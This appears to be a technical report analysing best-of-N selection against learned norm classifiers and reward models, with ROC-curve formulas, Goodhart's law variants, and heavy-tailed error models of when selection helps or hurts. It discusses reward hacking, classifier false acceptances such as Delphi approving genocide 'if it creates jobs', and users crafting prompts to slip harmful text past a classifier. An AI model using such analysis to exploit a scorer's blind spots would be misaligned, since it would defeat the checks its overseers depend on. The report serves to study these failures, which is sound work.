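# Best-of-N selection as optimization pressure against a learned norm classifier

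## What it means to choose the most acceptable of N candidates

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better output from a generator of texts or actions without retraining it. The generator produces N candidates for the same situation, a second model scores each one, and the system uses the candidate with the highest score. If the second model predicts whether people would find a text or action acceptable, it is called a norm classifier, and its score is the norm score (higher means more acceptable). Because the classifier makes mistakes, a search for the highest score finds some candidates that are good and some that were scored too high by error, and a larger N produces more of both.

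In an early example, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Delphi*, used a model of moral judgment, also called Delphi, to steer a story writer. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on a corpus of five-sentence stories, gave it an opening sentence and had it write five versions of the next one. Delphi scored each version together with the text before it, producing three numbers for positive, neutral and negative moral acceptability. The final score was the positive number minus the negative one. The program kept the version with the highest score and repeated the process for the third, fourth and fifth sentences. If several versions scored above 0.999, it picked one of them at random to keep the stories varied.

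The researchers ran this on 100 opening sentences and had three people rate each story. The raters scored how well the characters fared by the end, along with care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, four dimensions from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people moralize about. They were not asked directly how moral a story was. Stories chosen by Delphi scored highest on all five measures, with relative gains from 12.1% on sanctity (43.7 against 39.0) to 30.5% on care (51.3 against 39.3). Language quality hardly changed. For the opening "Sandy is Louie's mother", ordinary beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, produced a story in which the two had been married for many years, while in the version Delphi selected, Sandy loved her son.

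Those percentages compare Delphi with the strongest alternative on each dimension, usually the same procedure with a sentiment classifier in Delphi's place, so they do not measure the gain over unselected text. In these comparisons, only the differences on care and on the characters' fate were statistically significant. N was five throughout, so the experiment is decent evidence that a little selection by a norm score can improve human ratings of stories, but it does not show what would happen with 50 or 500 versions per sentence.

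### What the score stands in for

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. Each entry pairs a short description, such as helping a friend spread fake news, with a verdict ("it's bad"). *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verdicts came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. It also stresses that Delphi predicts what such people judge and does not establish what is morally true.

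The right action, the judgment of careful human raters, and the classifier's prediction can all differ. This report takes the raters' judgment as the true standard and examines how the norm score differs from it. (Raters can also be wrong about what is right, but a larger N raises no special difficulty there.) The score stands in for the raters because nobody can ask three people about each of 256 candidates every time a system acts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) similarly describes the reward model, the usual scorer in chatbot training, as a surrogate objective that researchers fit to human judgments and then optimize.

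A reward model usually learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, so only the differences between its scores carry information, as Liu and colleagues point out. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A norm classifier usually learns from labels such as "good" and "bad" instead, so its score has a natural cut-off.

Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8% of entries held out from training. The remaining errors are either false rejections, where the classifier scores an acceptable candidate as unacceptable, or false acceptances, where it scores an unacceptable candidate as acceptable. (Papers call a false acceptance a false positive or a false negative, depending on which class they label "positive".) Jiang and colleagues found false acceptances that depend on an added condition. Delphi labels "performing genocide" wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs", and torturing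 a cat becomes okay if others don't see it. They explain the first kind of case by arguing that an innocuous phrase which usually accompanies good actions can flip the verdict on a bad one.

The classifier's 92.8% accuracy is an average over the Norm Bank, but selection picks only the candidate with the highest score. If, as a rough approximation, each candidate is as hard to judge as a Norm Bank entry and errors are independent, a set of five contains at least one misjudged candidate 31% of the time, and a set of 16 does 70% of the time. Many of these errors are harmless. Wrongly rejecting a candidate does little harm while other good ones remain, and wrongly accepting one does harm only if it outscores every other candidate in the set. How often that happens depends on the scores the classifier gives to the candidates it misjudges, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure.

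### Three ways to use a norm score

Strict best-of-N selects the candidate with the highest norm score, using no other criterion. Each extra candidate adds another score that the winner has to beat.

A system can instead accept any candidate that scores above a threshold, typically the first one that passes. Drawing more candidates then makes it more likely that one passes, but only raising the threshold makes the test stricter. The standard way to show how such a test performs is the ROC curve, which plots the share of acceptable candidates that pass against the share of unacceptable ones that pass as the threshold changes. The story experiment combined the two procedures. If no candidate scored above 0.999, it took the one with the top score, and it treated all candidates above that level as equally good.

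Filter-then-rank uses two scores. The system discards the candidates that fail a norm or safety threshold and returns the survivor with the highest score for something else, such as helpfulness or progress in a game. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) describes this as a typical pipeline for current language models. In its formal version, the system draws N independent responses, filters them by whether a learned safety score reaches a threshold b, and ranks the rest by a learned reward. If no response reaches b, the system abstains. A larger N puts no extra pressure on the norm score, because the ranking doesn't use it, but it does intensify the competition among the survivors, including any that the filter wrongly accepted.

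### Why choosing counts as optimizing

These procedures optimize the output that reaches the user without changing the generator's weights. The user sees only the selected candidates, and high scores are more common among these than in the generator's raw output. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of best-of-N calls it perhaps the simplest way to optimize a proxy. The method can also be a strong one. In WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question answerer, choosing the best of 64 answers beat a model that the company had trained by reinforcement learning.

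The amount of optimization is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of outputs after selection and the base distribution, from which the generator draws before any selection. The divergence is the average, over the outputs the system returns, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each output's probability. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. In this report, selection pressure means how far selection moves the output away from the base distribution, as measured by this divergence.

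For best-of-N the calculation is short. Give each candidate a rank u within the base distribution, from 0 for the lowest norm score to 1 for the highest. If no two candidates tie, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. All N draws fall below u with probability u^N, so the rank of the winner has density N·u^(N−1). This density is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a candidate at rank u. The average of its logarithm over the winners is

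ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula for a threshold is simpler. If a share p of draws passes, accepting the first that passes gives a KL divergence of −ln p nats from the original distribution. Setting this equal to the best-of-N divergence gives the pass rate that matches a given N.

| N | Divergence of best-of-N (nats) | Pass rate of a threshold with the same divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.81 | 45% |
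| 16 | 1.84 | 16% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.1% |

The growth is slow, with each doubling of N adding a little under 0.7 nats. OpenAI puts the N needed for 10 nats at around 60,000. In its own work with reward models, reinforcement learning began to make results worse by the true objective at roughly 10 nats, an effect called overoptimization. The multiplying factor, N·u^(N−1), also never exceeds N, which by itself limits the harm a bad classifier can do when N is small. If the generator produces a dreadful candidate once in 10,000 draws, that candidate can reach the user at most 0.05% of the time when N is 5, and at most 2.6% when N is 256, however the classifier scores it.

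For years papers quoted the formula as an exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to generators with continuous outputs. The true value can be far below the bound. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a generator with two equally likely outputs, scored 0 and 1. Best-of-N returns the higher-scoring output with probability 1 − 1/2^N. As N increases, the divergence stays below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

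Norm scores often tie because classifiers saturate, giving a large share of ordinary, harmless candidates scores close to 1. If half of the candidates share the top score and the system breaks ties at random, the arithmetic is the same as in the two-output example, and extra candidates soon stop adding pressure. In general, if a share s ties at the top, the divergence cannot exceed −ln s. Delphi's 0.999 rule had this side effect, though the researchers introduced it for variety. Without such a rule, a system still ranks 0.99997 above 0.99991, so it applies the full pressure to differences that may mean nothing.

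### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law describes the risk of pressing hard on a measure. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", covers several mechanisms that behave differently as N grows. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four of them, three of which matter here.

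Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and the only unavoidable one. It arises when the measure M is the goal G plus random noise. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has positive noise, so its G tends to fall short of its M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, the expected gain in G is half the gain in M. The chosen candidate is then worse on average than its score suggests but still better than an unselected one, and more selection still helps. This depends on the distribution of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error has a heavier power-law tail than the goal, the goal and the measure can correlate negatively among the measure's top values.

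Extremal Goodhart occurs when the usual relationship between a measure and its goal no longer holds at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The world may work differently there, or the measure may be a simplification that fits well only in the region the data came from. A norm classifier is mainly exposed to the second. The Norm Bank contains a great deal about phone calls and rude guests but, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, too little about trade-offs such as mass genocide for a greater good, which Delphi judged badly. Best-of-N selects only from what the generator could already produce, but it picks the rare candidates with the highest scores, and at N = 256 the typical winner may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

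Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals that knows the measure and works to exploit it. A generator with fixed weights and no information about the classifier is not such an agent; when it produces candidates that the classifier misjudges, it does so by accident. Adversarial Goodhart becomes possible when a user writes prompts designed to get harmful text past the classifier, or when the generator can model the classifier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the weakness of its models as the reason to expect no adversarial effects, and warns that its results might not carry over to stronger models.

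The fourth variant, causal Goodhart, arises when somebody intervenes on the measure or its causes, as when a teacher changes the grades. Best-of-N only selects among finished candidates, so this variant does not apply under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions. The 2022 study of reward models uses the label more loosely, for a scorer that has learned to favour long answers because length correlates with quality, and predicts that the result will look much like the regressional case.

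If no scores tie, the highest-scoring of N candidates outscores a fresh single draw with probability N/(N + 1), which is 83% for N = 5 and 99.6% for N = 256. This holds for any classifier, even one that assigns scores at random. The rest of this report asks whether the chosen candidate also becomes more acceptable by the true standard as N grows. Where the norm is a plain yes or no, the answer depends on how the classifier's errors are distributed across its range of scores.

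## Theory for a yes-or-no norm: the classifier's error curve decides what a larger N does

If every candidate is either acceptable or unacceptable, an exact formula gives how often best-of-N returns an acceptable one. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives it for mathematics problems, where the candidates are answers and a language model scores how likely each one is to be correct. The proofs don't depend on the subject matter, so they also hold with "acceptable" in place of "correct".

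The formula needs the base rate p, which is the share of acceptable candidates in the base distribution for the given situation, and the classifier's ROC curve, T(F). F is the share of unacceptable candidates that pass a threshold, and T is the share of acceptable candidates that pass it. Both rise from 0 to 1 as the threshold falls. A classifier that scores at random has a diagonal curve, and a perfect classifier's curve goes straight up the left edge. Two classifiers with the same curve give the same results at every N, even if they work differently inside.

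The probability that best-of-N returns an acceptable candidate is

1 − N(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1,

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

The part after the minus sign is the probability that the winner is unacceptable. Each candidate is unacceptable with probability 1 − p. For an unacceptable candidate, let F be the share of unacceptable candidates that would outscore it, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The candidate wins only if the other N − 1 all score lower. Each one does so with probability ψ(F), which counts both unacceptable candidates and acceptable ones that the classifier has underrated. The factor N is there because any of the N candidates could be the unacceptable winner. For a perfect classifier the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N, so selection fails only when all N candidates are unacceptable.

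### When more candidates cannot hurt

The slope of the curve at a point is how common that score is among acceptable candidates, divided by how common it is among unacceptable ones. Multiplying the slope by the base odds, p/(1 − p), gives the odds that a candidate with that score is acceptable. A curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right, which means that a higher score never comes with worse odds.

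Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy of best-of-N never falls as N grows if the curve is concave. Their proof builds the curve out of straight pieces, but a shorter argument also works. Once the winner's score is known, the chance that the winner is acceptable depends only on that score. Adding a candidate can raise the top score but never lower it. So if higher scores never have worse odds, the winner's odds can't get worse on average.

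So for a yes-or-no norm, overoptimization requires a range of scores in which a higher score no longer means a higher chance of compliance. Such a range doesn't guarantee overoptimization. If it lies in the middle of the classifier's scores, the winner will usually score above it once N is large. But if it lies at the very top, every increase in N makes the winner more likely to come from it.

### Two classifiers with the same area under the curve

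Suppose 60% of a generator's candidates are acceptable, 39% are plainly bad and get low scores, and 1% are bad but score above everything else. Best-of-N returns a bad candidate in two cases: at least one of the N belongs to the overrated 1%, or all N are plainly bad. The probability is

1 − 0.99^N + 0.39^N.

A second classifier for the same generator gives low scores to 38% of candidates, all of them bad. It ranks the remaining bad ones, 2% of the total, scattered evenly among the acceptable ones. It overrates twice as many bad candidates as the first classifier. Its curve is concave, because it rises with slope 20 to T = 1 and then stays flat.

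| N | Bad winners, errors at the very top | Bad winners, errors mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 15% | 3.2% |
| 51 | 40% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.2% |

With the first classifier, five candidates works best. Beyond that, the candidates are already rarely all plainly bad, so each extra one helps little, and it adds nearly one percentage point to the chance of drawing an overrated one. From N = 51 on, the system would do better to use its first candidate without selection. With the second classifier, the chance of selecting a bad candidate levels off at about 3%, because once the plainly bad candidates are eliminated, the winner is effectively a random draw from a group in which 2 out of 62 are bad.

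Making the overrated candidates rarer changes the best N only slightly. If they are 0.1% of all candidates instead of 1%, with 40% still bad overall, the best N rises from 5 to 7. However, choosing too large an N does much less harm. At N = 100 the system returns a bad candidate 9.5% of the time, and selection remains better than no selection up to N = 510.

### Small N and large N depend on different parts of the curve

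The two columns agree at N = 2 because both classifiers have an area under the ROC curve of 0.975. Scherlis (2021), in *a generalization of roc auc for binary classifiers*, explains this standard measure of classifier quality as the probability that a randomly drawn acceptable item scores higher than a randomly drawn bad one. In best-of-2, the classifier affects the result only when one candidate is acceptable and the other is bad, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Both candidates are acceptable with probability p², so the accuracy is p² + 2p(1 − p) × area, and the gain over a single draw is p(1 − p)(2 × area − 1). In the example, the gain is 22.8 percentage points for either classifier.

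(Scherlis was working on a classifier for text in which somebody gets injured, and wanted a measure that gave more weight to one end of the curve. His version pits one item of one kind against several of the other. Dorner and colleagues credit it as the inspiration for their integral.)

As N grows, the winner's score moves toward the top of the range, and only the start of the curve, near F = 0, continues to matter. If the curve starts at T = 0 and is smooth there, with initial slope T′(0), the accuracy approaches

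T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p).

Unlimited selection multiplies the base odds of an acceptable candidate by the error curve's initial slope. Base odds of 1.5 to 1 and a slope of 20 give odds of 30 to 1, so 3.2% of winners are unacceptable. The first classifier's curve starts with a slope of 0, so in the limit every winner is unacceptable. If some positive share of acceptable candidates outscores every unacceptable one, accuracy goes to 1 as N grows.

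The limit depends on the generator as much as on the classifier. If a hard prompt cuts the acceptable share of candidates from 60% to 6% and the slope stays at 20, at least 44% of selections will be bad, however large N is. Getting from a base rate of 60% to 99.9% acceptable requires a slope of 666, meaning that at the highest scores the classifier must let through acceptable candidates at 666 times the rate of unacceptable ones. We can't tell whether it does from an area under the curve of 0.975, or any other value below 1.

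This is also why results at small N can't settle what happens at large N. Dorner and colleagues prove this for any classifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, any number n and any margin of error. There is a second classifier that matches the first one's accuracy within that margin for every N up to n but approaches 0% as N grows, and a third that matches it equally well but approaches 100%. They construct both by changing the curve only in a thin strip next to F = 0, which small sets of candidates almost never reach. For instance, if 1 candidate in 10,000 is bad and scores above everything else, such candidates make up at most 0.16% of the winners at N = 16, too few to notice in most experiments, but 63% at N = 10,000. If the curve is known to be concave, accuracy can't decline, but how much further it could rise is still unknown.

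Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, analyze how many answers a test must generate to rule this out by guaranteeing the whole curve of accuracy against N, up to some largest N, within a given margin. Part of that number is unavoidable and grows in proportion to the largest N divided by the margin, because a rare answer with a top score and the wrong label could still turn up. For 64 answers and a margin of about three percentage points, the ratio is 2,048. For 256 answers and a margin of one point, it is 25,600. The total number of answers needed also includes other terms.

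### Accepting the first candidate that passes

If a system instead draws until a candidate passes a threshold, the share of acceptable candidates among those that pass is pT/(pT + (1 − p)F), and the average number of draws is 1/(pT + (1 − p)F). Dorner and colleagues compare this method with best-of-N at the same average number of draws. When the curve is concave, threshold acceptance is always at least as accurate as best-of-N, and both methods approach the same limit.

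Best-of-N also imposes a cut-off on each candidate, the highest score among its N − 1 rivals, which varies from one set to the next. Its average rank within the base distribution is (N − 1)/N, the same as the rank of a fixed threshold that uses the same number of samples on average. When the curve is concave, a low cut-off lets in more additional bad candidates than a high cut-off keeps out, so the variation lowers accuracy.

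With the second classifier above, a threshold that passes the top 62% of candidates needs 1.6 draws on average and reaches the limit of 3.2% bad outputs. Best-of-5 uses about three times as many draws, and 4.0% of its outputs are bad.

The theorem doesn't cover the first classifier, whose curve isn't concave, but a well-placed threshold helps even more there. A threshold that passes every acceptable candidate also passes the overrated ones, and 1 in 61 accepted candidates (1.6%) is bad. Best-of-N selects a bad candidate at least 5.8% of the time, whatever the value of N. But a threshold set too high passes only the overrated candidates.

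*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes the same contrast for a system that draws a fixed number of candidates and picks at random among those that pass a threshold. Its accuracy depends on the average quality of all candidates above the threshold, while the accuracy of best-of-N, for large N, depends on the quality of the highest-scoring ones. With a fixed threshold, accuracy can't fall as the number of draws grows. Ties have a similar effect in best-of-N. Dorner and colleagues show that breaking ties at random is equivalent to joining two points of the error curve with a straight line. If Delphi's rule of treating all scores above 0.999 as equal covered the top 61% of candidates in the first example, the share of bad winners would settle at 1.6% instead of climbing toward 100%.

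We have to measure whether a real classifier's highest-scoring answers are better or worse than the average answer above a threshold. Iyengar used released answers to two sets of test questions, scored by eight language-model judges and by Weaver, a method that combines many weak scorers into one. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time, while an answer picked from those the judges accepted was right about 81% of the time. The order reversed on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where the answer with the highest Weaver score was right about 43% of the time and an answer picked from those accepted by a single judge call was right 46–49% of the time.

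Thresholds make the number of draws unpredictable and the draws hard to run in parallel. When the supply of candidates is limited, a strict threshold can reduce the number of tasks solved. Iyengar found that software agents given one attempt per task solved 32.5% of tasks, but only 25.1% after a filter with a threshold of 0.5 rejected some correct solutions. A threshold also has to be set again when the generator changes, which best-of-N avoids. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a stronger generator passed a fixed threshold more often than those from a weaker one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of correct answers passed.

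The ceiling may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues consider a generator trained by reinforcement learning to pass a threshold, with a penalty for moving away from the base distribution. As the penalty approaches zero, the ideal result of this training approaches the distribution that threshold acceptance produces. A generator trained this way would therefore have the same rate of false acceptances as threshold acceptance.

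### A bound that holds for any classifier

The results so far depend on the shape of the curve, which may be unknown near the top. Whatever the shape, best-of-N multiplies the frequency of any kind of candidate by at most N, a limit that follows from the earlier rank calculation.

For a more general proof, let q be the probability that a single draw is of the kind in question, such as a death threat. The winner can be a death threat only if at least one of the N candidates is. The probability that at least one is a death threat is at most the sum of the N separate probabilities, Nq, so the probability that the winner is one is also at most Nq.

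The bound holds whatever the scores are, even if they tie or the classifier was built to prefer death threats. The draws don't have to be independent either. If they are, the exact ceiling is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which the overrated 1% in the first example reaches. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N returns a given output with probability a^N − b^N, where a is the share of draws that score no higher than that output and b is the share that score strictly lower. The same bound follows for a single output, because a − b is the output's own probability and a^N − b^N is never more than N(a − b) for numbers between 0 and 1. A matching bound holds for threshold acceptance, with the average number of draws in place of N.

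A kind of output stays below 1% at N = 100 if the generator produces it less than once in 10,000 draws. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 draws without a case, and the result holds only for the prompts tested. A user can raise q by finding a prompt that makes death threats common. The bound also applies to acceptable outputs. If only 1% of candidates are acceptable, best-of-5 returns an acceptable one at most 5% of the time, even with a perfect classifier.

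### Checks on mathematics problems

Dorner and colleagues tested the formulas using open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families to write the answers and to score them. The scoring model reasoned through each answer and then rated its correctness from 0 to 10, and in some runs the researchers averaged five ratings. They generated 1,000 answers to each of a handful of problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then estimated the ROC curve and compared the predicted accuracy with the accuracy in simulated selection.

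The predictions fitted closely. The relative error was noticeable in one comparison, but the absolute error there was still below one percentage point. Because the same 1,000 answers supplied both the curve and the simulation, the close fit confirms only that the formula is right and that it works with coarse 0-to-10 scores. A designer choosing N would need to estimate the curve from one sample and predict the results for another, and these results don't show that this is possible.

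On one problem, several scoring models gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 and then separated. On another, threshold acceptance consistently beat best-of-N at equal compute, although one of the measured error curves wasn't entirely concave. The researchers also ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, using a small Qwen3 model to write the answers and two larger ones to score them. Threshold acceptance was ahead at low compute, and the gap closed as the number of draws rose. On GSM8K, the two scoring models performed equally well with few draws but differed noticeably with many.

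We can't infer the shape of a norm classifier's error curve from these results. The formula applies to acceptability as well as arithmetic, but we have to measure the initial slope again, using human judgments of the highest-scoring candidates.

### Where the assumptions matter

The theory describes one fixed situation, but a classifier's published ROC curve usually pools many. Pooling can overstate how well the classifier chooses among candidates for the same situation, because some of its measured performance comes from telling easy situations from hard ones. In Iyengar's data on software tasks, the area under the curve was 0.79 when he pooled the tasks and 0.75 within a task.

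Averages over situations can also hide overoptimization. Suppose the overrated 1% exists in only one situation out of ten, and the classifier is perfect in the other nine. At N = 100, the average share of bad winners is 6.3%, well below the original 40%. But in the tenth situation it is 63%. Real curves vary at least this much. Sarkar and Baichoo plotted accuracy against N for individual mathematics problems and found values spread from 0 to 1, though the average over all problems rose smoothly.

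The ROC curve also depends on the generator, since F and T are shares of that generator's candidates. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs passed the standard tests of HumanEval, a set of coding problems, using a stricter set of tests to determine which programs were wrong. The rate was 1.5% for a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% for GPT-4o. A norm classifier validated on the output of an older generator could have a very different curve on the output of a newer one.

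Independence is a reasonable assumption when a language model samples each of the N answers separately from the same prompt. It fails when the model writes the N options as a single list, because each option depends on the ones before it. The formula then no longer applies, and near-copies in the list make the effective N smaller than the nominal N. The factor-N bound still holds if q is the average frequency across the positions in the list.

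The last assumption is that the norm is yes-or-no, so a tactless remark and a death threat count as the same failure. If acceptability comes in degrees, the result also depends on how bad the overrated candidates are and how quickly scoring errors become rarer as they get larger.

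## Theory for graded scores: how errors in the upper tail take over

Suppose careful raters could assign each candidate a number, its true value V, for how acceptable it is. The norm score is then S = V + X, where X is the classifier's error. Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest S, which may be high because of a high value, a high error, or some of each. The effect of increasing N depends on which of these is the most likely cause of a very high score.

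### Normally distributed errors

Let V and X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2. Since value and error are interchangeable here, each accounts on average for half of any given score, so a candidate that scores s has an expected true value of s/2. Write M_N for the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The winning score averages √2·M_N, and the winner's expected true value is half of that:

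M_N/√2 ≈ 0.71·M_N.

A perfect scorer would reach a true value of M_N, which is 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100. This scorer reaches 1.09 and 1.77. Its winning scores average 2.18 and 3.55, so they overstate the true value by 1.09 and 1.77. The overstatement grows with N, but so does the true value, so the only reason to limit N is the compute that sampling takes.

With other variances, the gain is M_N·σ_V²/√(σ_V² + σ_X²), where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of value and error. A noisier classifier reduces the gain but never reverses it. At any noise level, the gain grows slowly with N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the classical result that M_N is at most √(2 ln N) and approaches it as N grows. In the example with unit variances, increasing N from 100 to 10,000 adds only 0.95 to the expected true value.

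If value and error are correlated but jointly normal, the expected value is still a straight-line function of the score. If the error falls by more than one point for each extra point of value, the line slopes downward and selection does harm from N = 2 onward. But a straight line can't produce the usual overoptimization pattern, in which value rises and then falls.

### When large errors are not rare enough

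*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of this reassurance to the normal distribution. Normal tails thin out at an accelerating rate. Of the draws that lie at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% lie at least five above. A high sum is therefore much more likely to come from two moderately large components than from one enormous one. For example, a sum of 8 is about nine million times as likely to come from 4 + 4 as from 8 + 0.

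Heavy tails thin out slowly, so a very high sum of value and error usually consists of one huge component and one ordinary one. If the error has the heavier tail, the huge component is almost always the error, and a very high score carries almost no information about value. The post gives conditions under which a candidate's expected value returns to the average of the base distribution as its score keeps rising. The error must be independent of the value, it must be subexponential (roughly, heavy-tailed enough for one large term to dominate a sum), and the value's tail must be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential, as with normal or bounded errors, the expected value keeps growing without limit, provided that the values themselves have no upper limit.

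In a crude example of this effect, the normal model holds for 99% of candidates. The other 1%, chosen independently of true value, have positive errors so large and variable that these errors alone determine which candidate wins. With probability 0.99^N, none of the N candidates has such an error, and selection works as before. Otherwise the winner is one of the 1%, whose true value averages zero. The winner's expected true value is therefore 0.99^N·M_N/√2.

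| N | Normal errors only | Huge errors on a random 1% | Huge errors on 1%, all below average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 23 | 1.36 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 | −0.80 |

When huge errors occur at random, the selected candidate's average true value peaks at N = 23 and then falls to zero, so generating 1,000 candidates brings no benefit. The average can't fall below zero if the errors are independent of true value. For any given error and best rival score, a candidate wins only if its true value exceeds the rival score minus the error, and requiring a value above a threshold can't lower the average.

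Selection can do worse than an unselected candidate only if errors depend on value. In the last column of the table, 2% of below-average candidates have a huge error and no others do. The share of overrated candidates is still 1%, but their values now average −0.80. The true value peaks earlier, at N = 16, and falls below that of an unselected candidate at around N = 120. This happens because the upper tail of the error is fatter among bad candidates than among good ones.

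The LessWrong post gives reasons why error might depend on a plan's true value, in both directions. Ambitious plans may vary more in their effects and also be harder to evaluate, while some very good plans, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. Norm scores add a further concern because, on a scale from 0 to 1, a fully acceptable candidate can't be scored too high, but a terrible one can be scored too high by almost 1. Delphi's approval of genocide "if it creates jobs" is an error of this kind. A bounded scale doesn't make such errors harmless, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Converting probabilities to log-odds, for example, would greatly stretch the top of the scale without changing which candidate wins.

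The direct evidence on tails comes from reward models. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, adapted a discrete optimization method to measure the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that heavy tails are common in real-world applications, so future sources of reward may have them. Their finding is mildly reassuring about the middle column of the table but is little help with the last one, where the problem is which candidates the classifier overrates.

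Kwa and colleagues' main theorem concerns reinforcement learning with a penalty on divergence from the base model. Under heavy-tailed error, some trained models can reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) argues that best-of-N avoids the severe form of this failure. If the reward's tail is lighter than any power law, even if it is heavier than exponential, the selected answer's reward grows no faster than a power of ln N. This limits how much the score can grow, but the true value can still fall back to average.

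*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows how slow the drift can be. If the chance of an error larger than t falls in proportion to t^(−ν), the remaining gain over the average eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), up to slowly varying factors. For ν = 2, a hundredfold increase in N leaves a tenth of the gain. The same analysis covers normal errors on a bounded scale of values, which is closer to how people rate text. If values are spread evenly up to a maximum, the winner's value approaches that maximum, with a shortfall of about σ_X/√(2 ln N). Halving the shortfall means raising N to its fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000, so extra candidates soon stop being worth generating even where they never hurt.

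### Four shapes, and whether decline is inevitable

A single formula covers all these cases. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each score by its rank u in the base distribution. Let r(u) be the average true value of candidates at rank u. The winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1), so its expected true value is

f(N) = ∫ r(u)·N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

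Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes that f can take as N grows. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall ("reward hacking"), fall and then rise ("reward grokking"), or fall from the start. In the second case they call the turning point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the score and the divergence from the base distribution continue to increase while the true value declines. In the table above, the thresholds are N = 23 for huge errors at random and N = 16 for huge errors on below-average candidates. To find a threshold, one sets the derivative of f to zero:

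∫ r(u)·(1 + N ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0.

This needs an estimate of r, and therefore true judgments of candidates across the whole range of scores, including the highest.

Their main theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", has three conditions. First, stronger selection must shift probability toward higher ranks, meaning that the ratio of the new density to the old one strictly increases with rank. Second, the derivative of the log density with respect to the selection setting must be continuous and strictly increasing in rank. Third, the true reward must be bounded and non-negative. Best-of-N meets the first two, since the density ratio for two values of N is proportional to a positive power of u, and the derivative is 1/N + ln u. Ratings on a finite scale meet the third. Under these conditions, f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

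If true reward rises with rank all the way to the top, every condition of the theorem holds and more selection always helps. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the rise and fall is "an inevitable property of a broad class of inference-time mechanisms". Whether a decline occurs depends on the scorer. A true reward that slopes downward at the highest ranks does force an eventual decline, and Khalaf and colleagues are right that this slope determines the direction of f at large N. They also derive the initial direction from the slope of r at the lowest ranks, but this can't be right for best-of-N, because every rank has equal weight at N = 1. The gain from a second candidate is twice the covariance between rank and true value, taken over all ranks.

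Even the claim of at most one turning point fails as stated. Let the true reward be 1 for ranks between 0 and 0.5 and between 0.9 and 0.99, and 0 everywhere else. The formula gives

f(N) = 0.5^N + 0.99^N − 0.9^N.

This falls from 0.59 at N = 1 to 0.37 at N = 3, rises to 0.71 at N = 25 and falls back to 0.37 at N = 100. The proof relies on a result about how often a function can change sign after averaging, but that result requires one fixed function, and the function in the proof changes with N. A narrower version still holds. If r rises up to some rank and falls from there on, f has at most one peak. For an arbitrary classifier, though, a decline between N = 1 and N = 3 could still be followed by a large gain at N = 25 and a collapse at N = 100.

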